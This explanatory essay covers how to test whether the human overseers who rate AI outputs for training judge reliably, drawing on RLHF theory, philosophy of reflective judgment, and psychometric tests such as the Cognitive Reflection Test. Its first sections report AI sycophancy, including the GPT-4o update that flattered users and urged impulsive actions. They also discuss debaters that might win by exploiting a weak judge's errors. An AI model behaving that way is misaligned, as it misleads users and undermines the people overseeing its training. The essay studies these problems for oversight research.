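# Tests of whether a person's reflective endorsements can be trusted

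## What does it mean to rely on a person's considered approval?

Developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. People judge which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is acceptable, and the developer uses those judgements to change how the system writes. An overseer is anyone whose approvals or ratings serve to train, correct or authorise an AI system, such as a contractor paid to compare answers or a user who presses a thumbs-up button. A reflective endorsement is an approval that a person gives, or would still give, after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. Since a system ends up doing more of whatever its overseers approve, it would help to know whose endorsements are sound, preferably before training starts. The tests that might reveal this assess the person, and many of them come from psychology and long predate AI.

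### How one choice becomes a habit of the system

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia but isn't sure. An overseer compares two candidate replies, one that warmly confirms Sydney and one that corrects him to Canberra. She has forty more comparisons to do and half believes the answer is Sydney, so she picks the friendly reply. The developer stores the question, both replies and her choice. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes such comparisons as one of the two dominant forms of supervision where a program cannot simply check the answer. The other is scoring against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

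The method that uses these comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, overseers rank the outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings wherever several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses these rankings to build a reward model, which predicts human approval and can score any output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the AI system to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. The overseers take part only in the first step. After that, the reward model scores outputs in their place, including replies to questions they never saw.

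Training can turn overseers' slight preference for agreement into a system that mostly agrees with users' mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If overseers prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it 55% of the time, d is about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(βd), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the system agreed with the mistake in 20% of its replies before training, and all agreeing replies score alike, as do all corrections, that share rises to about 40% with β at 5 and about 65% with β at 10.

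In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general result about sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Under light training pressure, sycophancy rises when the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. They traced this gap in scores to a bias in how people compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one. For each question where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they also generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply out of many made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

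The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the experiment measured reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. Attributing the gap to human bias therefore relies on the theory and on earlier findings that people tend to prefer replies that match a user's beliefs.

One careless click does little harm. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that random errors around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but errors that lean the same way for a long time do not, even when overseers work independently. If most overseers share the leaning, checking whether they agree with one another will not expose it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on leanings caused by stress, for instance among workers who also review distressing material. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit and have no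 data showing that it happens. But the statistics hold for any shared leaning, so an overseer's habits of judgment matter more than her individual slips.

A preference can also spread beyond the behavior a developer meant to train. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than replies to the same problem that didn't. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. But during training, goblin mentions also increased in replies that did not use the personality, at nearly the same relative rate, and they appeared in GPT-5.5, which never offered it. OpenAI attributes the problem to the reward signal and does not trace it to any person's ratings. Mentioning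 goblins is harmless, but a preference for flattery could spread in the same way.

### Quick approval, considered approval and ideal approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company suspects that this and several other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers, who had spent much longer with it, thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called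 that the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up is a snap approval of a single reply, given by the person the reply has just pleased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worst where the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception tends to favour replies that share it. They have not tested this, but a thumbs-up button does have the person who asked rate the answer. A considered approval (or disapproval) is one that a person reaches after some inquiry and with time to weigh it. The testers' unease was closer to this, though it was vague and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. Nobody went back to the same users a month later, told them how the update had treated people in distress, and asked whether they still approved.

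In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe an extreme version of that last kind of verdict. They expect people to answer direct questions mostly with fast, heuristic judgment, but developers would like the answers to reflect slow deliberation too. So they imagine a person who has been told about their biases, has access to all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as necessary. They define an aligned AI system as one that gives the answer this person would give. They call the end state of this process reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy.

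A person seeks reflective equilibrium by revising her verdicts on cases and her general principles until they agree. For example, an overseer might approve a chatbot's reply assuring a grieving man that no vet could have saved his dog, when in fact a vet could have, while also believing that a chatbot should never tell people falsehoods. Her approval and her principle conflict, so she has to revise one of them. She might withdraw the approval, or she might soften the principle to allow for kindness, then apply it to a patient who asks about a diagnosis and dislike the result, which would lead her to revise again. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, in which a person only makes her existing opinions consistent, from a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from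 elsewhere. Nobody completes the wide version, and John Rawls, who gave the method its standard form, doubted "whether one can ever reach this state".

People might still disagree after careful reflection. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith considers whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, and thinks people could still care a good deal about extending it their way. On that view, two careful overseers may reach different conclusions without either having made a mistake.

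Any test has to work with approvals that people actually give, so much depends on what makes an approval considered. Rawls set strict conditions in his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts and let everyone concerned state their side, and must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. The overseer in the Sydney example fails the inquiry condition, and the user who clicks a thumbs-up under a compliment has a stake in the result. Rawls also preferred cases from ordinary life, which people have had a chance to reflect on, but overseers of a powerful AI system will often have to judge unfamiliar ones.

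Rawls also required a competent judge to have normal intelligence, knowledge of the world and of the case, willingness to reconsider, awareness of their own biases, and the imagination to weigh other people's interests as if they were their own. He refused to define competence by the verdicts a person reaches. He wanted to use competent judges' verdicts as evidence for moral principles, and the argument would be circular if accepting those principles were what made a judge competent. A test of overseers can likewise look for traits that ought to accompany good judgment without first settling which moral verdicts are right.

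A person's considered approval can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well and still make a grossly mistaken decision with full confidence. Some philosophers also object to excluding hesitant judgments. For example, a person with far-right commitments may be only weakly drawn to equality, and excluding that hesitant judgment would discard the one opinion most likely to improve the rest.

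### What an approval is a guide to

Calling an approval mistaken assumes there was something to get right. That could be a fact that doesn't depend on what the overseer thinks, such as the safe dose of a drug. It could also be the overseer's own values, which a hurried choice may not reflect. But the approval may be more like a vote, a decision she is entitled to make, in which case whether she got it right is largely irrelevant.

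Coyne sorts the work of annotators, the people who label training data, along similar lines. In the model he calls extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. An annotator should answer as she thinks the designers would, and she might be asked, "Which best fits company policy?" If the designers disagree with her answer, they have no reason to keep it. When the annotator is also the designer, the question is whether her quick choices match what she would endorse on reflection.

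On the evidence model, an annotator's verdict gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not know. Her expertise matters when the verdict concerns a plain fact. The verdict may instead concern what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. In that case, she may be good at judging what other people think, or she may just be one member of a representative sample, which requires no special skill.

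Under the authority model, annotators give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept. His example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, and he thinks the public should have a binding say.

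A competence test works well when annotators serve as an extension of the designers, who can label some examples themselves and see how often the annotators match them. It also works when annotators provide evidence about facts. Agreement among annotators is informative there too, since people who track the same reality should tend to converge. The test works badly when annotators have authority as representatives. A group that represents a divided public ought to disagree, so Coyne advises against checking such a group for either agreement or a match with the designers' labels. Removing the low scorers would also make the group less representative, and its authority rests only on being representative. The main objection to choosing overseers by examination starts from the fact that citizens do not lose the vote for being overconfident.

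Coyne allows that authority and evidence can combine, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind people both because they track the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Checking that members understood the question would presumably be compatible with a panel of that kind, but ranking them by the quality of their conclusions would be harder to reconcile with it.

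In practice, a single click often serves all of these purposes. Coyne quotes instructions that asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether the standard is company policy, the annotator's conscience or the community's. He recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. In the Sydney comparison, the overseer's choice was wrong as evidence about geography but may have been exactly right as a reading of the tone her employer wants. A test that gave her a single score for "good judgment" would hide that difference.

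### Measuring a judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether a filter could separate good judges from bad ones, and warns that good filters may not exist. Assessing any proposed filter requires a few terms from measurement theory.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams every time it weighs the same bag of flour is reliable, even if the bag weighs 450 grams. Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A written quiz on road signs is a valid measure of whether someone knows the signs but a poor measure of whether they can park. To find out whether a test is valid, the tester needs a criterion, an independent standard of success to check it against. For example, a school can use the grades that pupils earn two years later as the criterion for its entrance exam.

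Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about seven such days in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give different answers to cases that differ, as a good smoke alarm does when it sounds for a fire but not for burnt toast. A person can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

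Overseers are hard to assess against a criterion because many moral questions have no known correct answers. Three properties are still plausible signs of a judge worth following, and the first is calibration. Rawls's demand that a judge feel certain makes sense only if her certainty tends to go with being right. A developer could also use a calibrated overseer's confidence to decide which of her labels to rely on.

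Another test is whether a person's answer stays the same when the question is reworded or the cases are reordered. A framing effect is a change of answer caused by wording that leaves the substance of the question unchanged, and an order effect is a change caused by the order in which cases appear. Carlsmith describes an AI system capable enough to predict that a person will give different answers depending on how it phrases the question. When a person's answer depends on the phrasing in this way, whoever phrases the question in effect decides the answer.

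The remaining candidate is resistance to drift. Drift is a gradual shift in a person's standard of judgment over a series of decisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends periodic audits. If an overseer's standard for an acceptable answer falls over a thousand comparisons, the resulting errors all lean the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them.

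Measuring calibration requires right answers to score against. Rewording and drift are easier to study because a tester can compare a person's answers with one another without knowing which are correct. But these comparisons can miss consistent mistakes. An overseer who approved the Sydney reply in every wording, from the first comparison of the day to the last, would pass both tests.

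## How can a test of judgment be checked when there is no answer key?

A developer who writes a quiz to pick out good overseers needs to check scores against how often each person's approvals turn out to be right. This is easy for questions like the capital of Australia, but the developer could look up those answers without an overseer. Good overseers matter most when the answers can't be looked up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions questions that require deeper expertise than any human has, and tasks such as designing the best transit system, which may require more reasoning than a person can do. The developer can therefore validate the quiz only on questions for which the quiz is hardly needed.

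Checking a test of judgment without an answer key is known as the criterion problem. There are two possible ways to address it, both much older than AI. People's performance on questions with known answers may predict their performance on the rest, and good judgment may show signs that a tester can recognize without knowing the answers.

### The key in the barrel

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume remarks that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if the barrel had stayed full, though it would have been harder to convince the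 bystanders.

The kinsmen disagreed with each other and with the crowd, so both would have failed a test that rewarded agreement. Finding the key in the barrel proved they were right about the iron and leather, but it didn't settle whether the wine was good, which is what they had been asked.

For works of art, Hume takes the standard to be the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who combine delicacy of taste, practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He asks, "By what marks are they to be known?" and answers that this is a question of fact, which people have to argue out like any other. Hume's critics have replied that the account is circular, since nobody can tell whether a person has practised on beautiful things without knowing which things are beautiful. Peter Kivy, in a 1967 essay that Searle (2017) discusses, conceded this for practice and comparison but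 not for delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice, which a tester can look for without first deciding which poems are good.

Instead of an answer key, Hume uses works that have pleased people in many countries and ages, but such a collection can go out of date. He thought ranking John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Few readers today would share his confidence, and many would rank Bunyan higher. An examiner in Hume's day who tested critics on that comparison would have failed some good ones.

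Hume allowed that good judges can differ without fault, as when a man prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) makes these blameless differences central to its reading of Hume. On that reading, the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes such differences, and the judges need not converge.

### Credentials for moral judges

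Rawls refused to define competent moral judges by their verdicts, so he needed another reason to think that intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy pick out people who judge well. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* he argues that experience has shown which traits help people come to know things. He contrasts this with ideologies, which tie competence to race or class, though neither has a known connection to knowledge. His evidence therefore comes from inquiries that do have answers, and he assumes that it carries over to morals. The evidence is weaker for sympathy, and so is his wording. He writes that intellectual virtues "are found" to help inquiry of every type, but that the habits of sympathy "are believed" to be necessary for fair decisions.

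The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the moral version of this difficulty the credentials problem. People who need a moral expert cannot tell whether the advice they get is right, because anyone who already knew the right answer would not need the expert. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) also holds that a moral expert must know moral theory. This makes a tester's job harder, because the tester would first have to settle which theory is correct, a step Rawls had tried to avoid.

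One reply is that requiring an answer key sets too high a standard. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that expertise can exist only where something other than the expert's own faculty of judgment can show whether a judgment was good, as winning does in chess. Regina Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, answers that this condition would rule out far too much. People can check their perceptions only against other perceptions, yet some people, such as air traffic controllers and piano tuners, plainly perceive better than others. Physicists, doctors and lawyers also justify a judgment by how well it fits with many other judgments and principles, and Rini argues that this should be good enough for ethics too.

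The comparison with law is convincing. Medicine is a harder case, because a patient's death can refute a diagnosis even if the diagnosis fitted everything else the doctor believed. Rini responds that even such observations may depend on medical theory. That may be so, but a doctor can't easily reinterpret a death, and most moral verdicts are never tested against anything comparable.

Another way to check someone's judgment is to see how people fare after taking their advice. If a woman's neighbours regularly follow her advice about their marriages and quarrels, and their lives keep going better afterwards, that is some evidence that she judges well. The neighbours need some moral sense to recognise an improvement, but less than they would need to work out the advice themselves. The check is weakest when doing the right thing can make a person's life worse, since an employee who follows good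 advice to report fraud may lose her job.

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends relying on other people's moral judgment. She argues that moral testimony gives a listener good grounds for belief in the same way, in principle, as other testimony. If she is right, an overseer's word can support a moral claim much as a witness's word supports a factual one, but the developer still has to decide which overseer to believe.

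### Questions with known answers

A known-answer item is a question whose right answer is known to the tester but not to the person being tested. A developer can slip these items in among ordinary comparisons, score each overseer on them, and rely on the high scorers for the other comparisons.

A test of judgment works only if the differences it finds between people last. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) describes the opposite assumption, the random expert hypothesis, which holds that one expert outscores another because of random stressors rather than any lasting difference between them. Anyone who averages experts' opinions without looking at their performance makes this assumption. A developer can test it for overseers by checking whether their scores on one batch of items predict their scores on the next.

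It is much harder to check whether skill carries over to questions without known answers. A question gets into an answer key because someone has settled it, so the questions in the key tend to be easier and more factual than those left out. An overseer who catches 95% of false claims about geography might still approve of a chatbot telling a grieving man, falsely, that no vet could have saved his dog. Forecasting is unusual because events eventually reveal the answers to questions that were hard when people answered them.

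Sandwiching offers a partial check. The tester picks tasks on which specialists succeed but both an AI system and unaided non-specialists fail, then asks the non-specialists to do the tasks with the system's help. The tester scores their work against the specialists' answers. The method gets its name because the AI system knows more than the non-specialists but less than the specialists. The design imitates scalable oversight, meaning methods for letting people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do, but the tester still has an answer key.

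Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early trial. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many academic subjects and timed questions about long passages. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had without it. The trial was meant to show that the design was workable, and it compared ways of answering rather than individual participants. But the same set-up could rank overseers by how often a misleading assistant fools them.

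Every sandwiching experiment needs specialists who already know the answer. A developer could start with amateurs checked by specialists and move on to specialists checked by the world's best experts, but nobody is left to check those experts. Success at one level makes success at the next more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Performance on questions with known answers may not carry over to harder ones. Irving and Askell discuss debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Their stated intuition is that debaters would expose the errors of a judge above some threshold of ability, but would win by exploiting the errors of a weaker judge. If this is right, two judges with similar scores on known-answer items could produce very different results on harder questions because one is just above the threshold and the other just below.

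### Agreement with other judges

When no answer key exists, a tester can try to build one from the judges' own answers. The standard method, from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), estimates the right answers and each observer's error rates together. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where several observers may note different answers and nobody has the true one. The method works as follows for overseers who mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

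1. Take the majority's answer on each reply as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat that guess as correct and work out each overseer's error rates, meaning how often she rejects acceptable replies and how often she accepts unacceptable ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is acceptable. This is proportional to the share of all replies that are acceptable, multiplied by the probability that each overseer would have answered as she did if the reply were acceptable. Do the same for "unacceptable" and compare the two.
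4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the first guess, until the numbers stop changing.

The method handles several kinds of bad judge well. An overseer who clicks at random has almost no influence. If an overseer misreads the instructions and swaps the two buttons, the calculation in effect reverses her answers, making them as useful as a careful colleague's. A few reliable overseers can also outweigh a larger number of careless ones.

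The method depends on the assumption in step 3 that the overseers err independently once the true answer is fixed, because multiplying the probabilities together makes sense only in that case. If the overseers tend to make the same mistakes, the method counts one error as several pieces of evidence.

Suppose five overseers each mark the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Eighty replies are straightforward, half of them acceptable, and all five overseers mark these correctly. The other 20 flatter the user while confirming a false belief, and none is acceptable. Four overseers like the flattery and approve all 20. The fifth notices the falsehoods and rejects them.

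| | Replies judged correctly | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 80% | 100% |
| The fifth overseer | 100% | 80% |

Ranking the overseers by agreement puts the only one without a blind spot last, and Dawid and Skene's method doesn't correct this. The first guess counts 60 replies as acceptable. She rejected 20 of those, so step 2 gives her a 33% error rate on acceptable replies, while the other four appear to make no errors. Even if the developer cautiously assumes that each of the four errs 5% of the time, step 3 puts the odds that a flattering reply is acceptable at about 65,000 to 1. Further rounds don't change the result, and hiring more overseers who like flattery would raise the odds further.

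A few items with known answers would expose the problem if some of them contained flattering falsehoods. But the developer would think to include those only if they already suspected the blind spot.

### Telling cases apart and answering consistently

A tester can also ignore other people's answers and look only at the pattern in one person's. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed having a judge rate a set of cases more than once, then dividing her discrimination by her inconsistency. This is called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, partly after the statistician William Cochran. Discrimination is the variance between her average ratings for different cases, multiplied by the number of times she rates each one. Inconsistency is the variance among her ratings of the same case. A good judge has high discrimination and low inconsistency, and therefore a high ratio.

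For example, suppose an overseer scores each of three replies out of ten, twice. She gives the first reply 2 and 3, the second 5 and 5, and the third 9 and 8. Her discrimination is 18.2 and her inconsistency is 0.33, so the ratio is about 55. A second overseer gives the same replies 5 and 7, 6 and 4, and 7 and 6. His ratio is 0.8, because his ratings of a single reply vary more than his averages for different replies. Using both quantities catches people who would pass on one alone, such as an overseer who gives every reply a 6, which is perfectly consistent but does not discriminate between replies.

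The ratio doesn't depend on whether better replies get higher ratings. If the first overseer reversed her scale and gave 8 and 7, 5 and 5, and 1 and 2, her ratio would still be 55. An overseer who rated replies only by length, or who reliably preferred flattery, could get a ratio just as high. All five overseers in the example could have excellent ratios.

Some evidence suggests that the ratio tracks accuracy where a tester can measure both. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cite a 2009 experiment by Weiss and others in which experienced golfers putted at targets. The golfers' accuracy correlated strongly with the ratio, which combines consistency and discrimination. But golfers see where every ball stops, so a golfer who tended to miss to the left has probably noticed and corrected it. Overseers seldom learn that an approval was a mistake, so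 they may never correct a consistent bias, and the ratio can't detect one.

Mellers and colleagues tested a related idea on "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of forecasters in large tournaments on predicting world events. They asked people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" when the phrases described different events. A consistent person should give a phrase similar numbers whatever the event, and a discriminating person should give "almost certain" and "almost impossible" very different numbers. The first of their two surveys included 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters and 92 undergraduates. Across both surveys, the superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better on consistency, discrimination and tests of logical coherence. So people already identified as good judges by an answer key also tended to do well on measures that don't need one. Superforecasters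 were also more intelligent and more open-minded than the average forecaster, which may explain both their accuracy and their results on these measures. A difference between groups also doesn't show that a tester could identify an individual good judge by her consistency.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

In 2004, the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that can favour a minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting accurately.

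Suppose a group is asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. 60% say Sydney and predict that 80% of people will agree. The other 40% say Canberra, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 70% will say Sydney. The geometric mean of the predictions for Canberra is about 24%, well below its actual 40%, so the people who chose it score ln(0.40/0.24), or about 0.5. Those who chose Sydney score about −0.2. People who know the answer are often more aware of the popular error than the people who make it, who tend not to realise that the question is one they could get wrong.

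Prelec designed the method to reward honesty. He proved that in a large group, if everyone starts from the same background assumptions and everyone else answers honestly, a person maximises her expected score by answering honestly too. An honest answer can still be mistaken, and in 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy adapted the idea to find correct answers by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

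This could give the fifth overseer the highest score. If the other four each expect only 10% of the group to reject a flattering reply, the actual 20% counts as surprisingly common. But she scores well only because her colleagues don't anticipate her view. If they know that a few people always object to flattery, and predict 25%, her answer is less common than expected and she comes last again. An overseer who rejected every reply containing a semicolon would also score well, because nobody would have predicted it. Five people are far too few for Prelec's proof to apply, but a larger group wouldn't solve the problem for moral questions. Opponents in a long-running moral dispute usually know how common each other's views are, so neither side's answer is much of a surprise.

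### A test on working reviewers

In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) looked for signs of good judgment in how people work. They used six months of records from an accounting platform where an AI model categorises each transaction and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the result. The records cover 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed the model's prediction 71% of the time.

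Sinha and Pandey scored 3,579 pairings of a bookkeeper with a client business, each with at least 20 reviews. Average time per review counted for 40% of the score, with full marks for 30 to 300 seconds. Rarely undoing one's own decisions counted for 30%, and long unbroken runs of confirming or of correcting counted for the other 30%. They describe the high scorers as fast and consistent. To validate the score, they measured the share of corrections that no other reviewer later overturned. High-scoring pairings did worse on this measure, averaging 68.8% compared with 98.7% for the rest.

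This is partly because the formula would give full marks to a bookkeeper who spent a minute on each transaction and confirmed every one. It measures consistency but not discrimination between cases, a weakness that Weiss and Shanteau's ratio corrects.

Sinha and Pandey then divided the pairings that seldom revised their own decisions into 1,211 "experts", with survival of at least 85%, and 577 "overconfident" pairings below that. Survival averaged 99.2% in the first group and 5.2% in the second. Some gap was certain because they had sorted the pairings by survival, but they treat the gap as strong evidence. The two groups together average about 69%, so they are probably the same high-scoring pairings as before and add no separate confirmation. The overconfident group's higher score on working habits, 76.2 against 70.1, is more informative.

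That group may also be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the "overconfident" may be people who hardly ever corrected anything. If a bookkeeper makes only one correction for a client and a colleague reverses it, that pairing's survival is 0%. About 98% of all corrections survived, so the low-survival pairings can account for only a small share of them.

Survival is a weak criterion because it means only that no colleague overturned the correction. A wrong correction survives if colleagues share the mistake, as Sinha and Pandey acknowledge, or if nobody looks at it again. Bookkeepers on the platform typically serve a fixed set of clients, so colleagues may rarely review their corrections. Sinha and Pandey also have a stake in the subject, since both work for Docyt, which sells AI bookkeeping software. They don't name the platform they studied, but it is presumably Docyt's own.

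Sinha and Pandey did try a criterion that doesn't depend on colleagues' objections. For 120 pairings, they estimated how much each one's labels helped to reproduce the AI model, averaging over many combinations of the other pairings. The estimates correlated with none of their measures of quality. The only correlation was a weak one, with the number of labels a pairing had supplied (r = 0.24). They explain that the model in effect learns from a majority vote on each recurring type of transaction, so removing one reviewer rarely changes anything. A bookkeeper's correct labels therefore made little difference, because her colleagues had usually either given the same answer or outvoted her.

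## Do tests of reflective thinking pick out good judges?

Sinha and Pandey tried to infer good judgment from how quickly and consistently bookkeepers worked, but their score failed its own check. Psychologists have more direct tests of whether people stop to think, and a developer could give one to every prospective overseer in a few minutes. But people who stop to think can still judge badly. An overseer judging the chatbot's false assurance to the man whose dog died may be disposed to reflect, so she doesn't approve the reply just because it sounds kind. She could still reflect badly, for example by never asking how she would know whether a vet could have helped. Or she could reason correctly and approve the reply because she doesn't much care whether people are deceived. Most of the tests measure whether or how well people reflect, and only a few have anything to do with values.

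### A sum with a tempting wrong answer

The best-known test is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one of them, people have to work out the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when buying both costs $1.10. Most quickly answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Frederick thought that anyone who checked the first answer that came to mind would see the mistake.

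One objection is that the CRT tests maths rather than reflection. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) found that CRT scores depended more on the ability to calculate than on reflection. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) examined the objection through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team included Frederick and two people who had argued that the CRT was only a maths test. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT-style questions and eight maths questions of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The two scores correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after correction for measurement error, so the tests overlap a great deal.

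The CRT was still the better predictor of most of the other measures. The table shows the weight of each test in predicting people's other answers from both tests together. A weight of 0 means that the test added nothing.

| What the scores predicted | CRT | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Answers to tempting questions that need little or no maths | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Accepting evolution and rejecting religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense | 0.29 | 0.17 |
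| Choices about delay and risk | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Meyer and colleagues then told people which questions they had got wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people could do some of the sums they had missed. The revised scores were more like maths test scores. They predicted numeracy better than the original scores did, but were worse at predicting choices about delay and risk or answers to the non-mathematical questions. This is good evidence that the original scores partly measured whether people notice a mistake without being told. Overseers need that ability because nobody tells them which of their approvals to reconsider.

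The other results are less helpful to someone choosing overseers. A tester can treat rejecting religion as a sign of good judgment only if they have already decided that religion is false. For choices about delay and risk, Meyer and colleagues counted how often people picked the options that high scorers had picked in earlier research. Those results show that high scorers tend to choose alike, but not that they choose well. A panel of high scorers would probably be less religious than the public, which is a problem for any panel whose authority depends on representing the public.

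### What people think while they answer

Testers usually assume that a correct CRT answer came from reflection and that a tempting wrong one didn't. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Tell Us What You Really Think* by asking people to think aloud during a verbal version of the test. One question asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. The tempting answer is first, and the correct one is second. Thinking aloud did not noticeably change people's scores. In a conference abstract with the same title, Byrd and Sirota (2021) reported that 69–80% of correct answers involved reflection and 72–76% of tempting wrong answers did not.

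The usual assumption, that correct answers come from reflection and tempting wrong answers from a lack of it, is less accurate for the mathematical CRT. Byrd and colleagues cite an earlier think-aloud study in which 77% of correct answers were correct from the start, while people gave 39% of the tempting wrong answers despite some reflection. They also cite an experiment in which people answered first under time pressure or mental distraction and then again after deliberating. Of those who were right after deliberating, 67% had been right the first time.

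These percentages are approximate, because Byrd and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately about which recordings showed reflection, and in their online study one researcher did all the rating. Still, a fair number of people clearly pass because the right answer is the first one that occurs to them. An overseer with good instincts would be valuable, but good instincts about arithmetic probably come from practice with arithmetic, so a developer can infer little from them about someone's instincts for spotting flattery.

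Some people also pass because they have seen the questions before. In Byrd and colleagues' campus study, participants mentioned recognising at least one question in about 27% of the recordings, and one had seen the questions on TikTok. Participants who were familiar with the questions gave more correct answers, by 1.13 standard deviations on campus and 0.90 online. Earlier research found that the mathematical CRT keeps its predictive value when people retake it. But job applicants have much more reason than study volunteers to look up the answers.

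A 2025 philosophy paper, *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, raises a different problem, which is that a person can work out the race question by picturing the runners, without asking whether her evidence supports "second" or "first". She reasons correctly but doesn't examine her grounds for belief. An overseer checking a chatbot's medical claim has to examine the grounds for the claim, because it may be correctly inferred from a false premise.

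### Does a high score carry over to other decisions?

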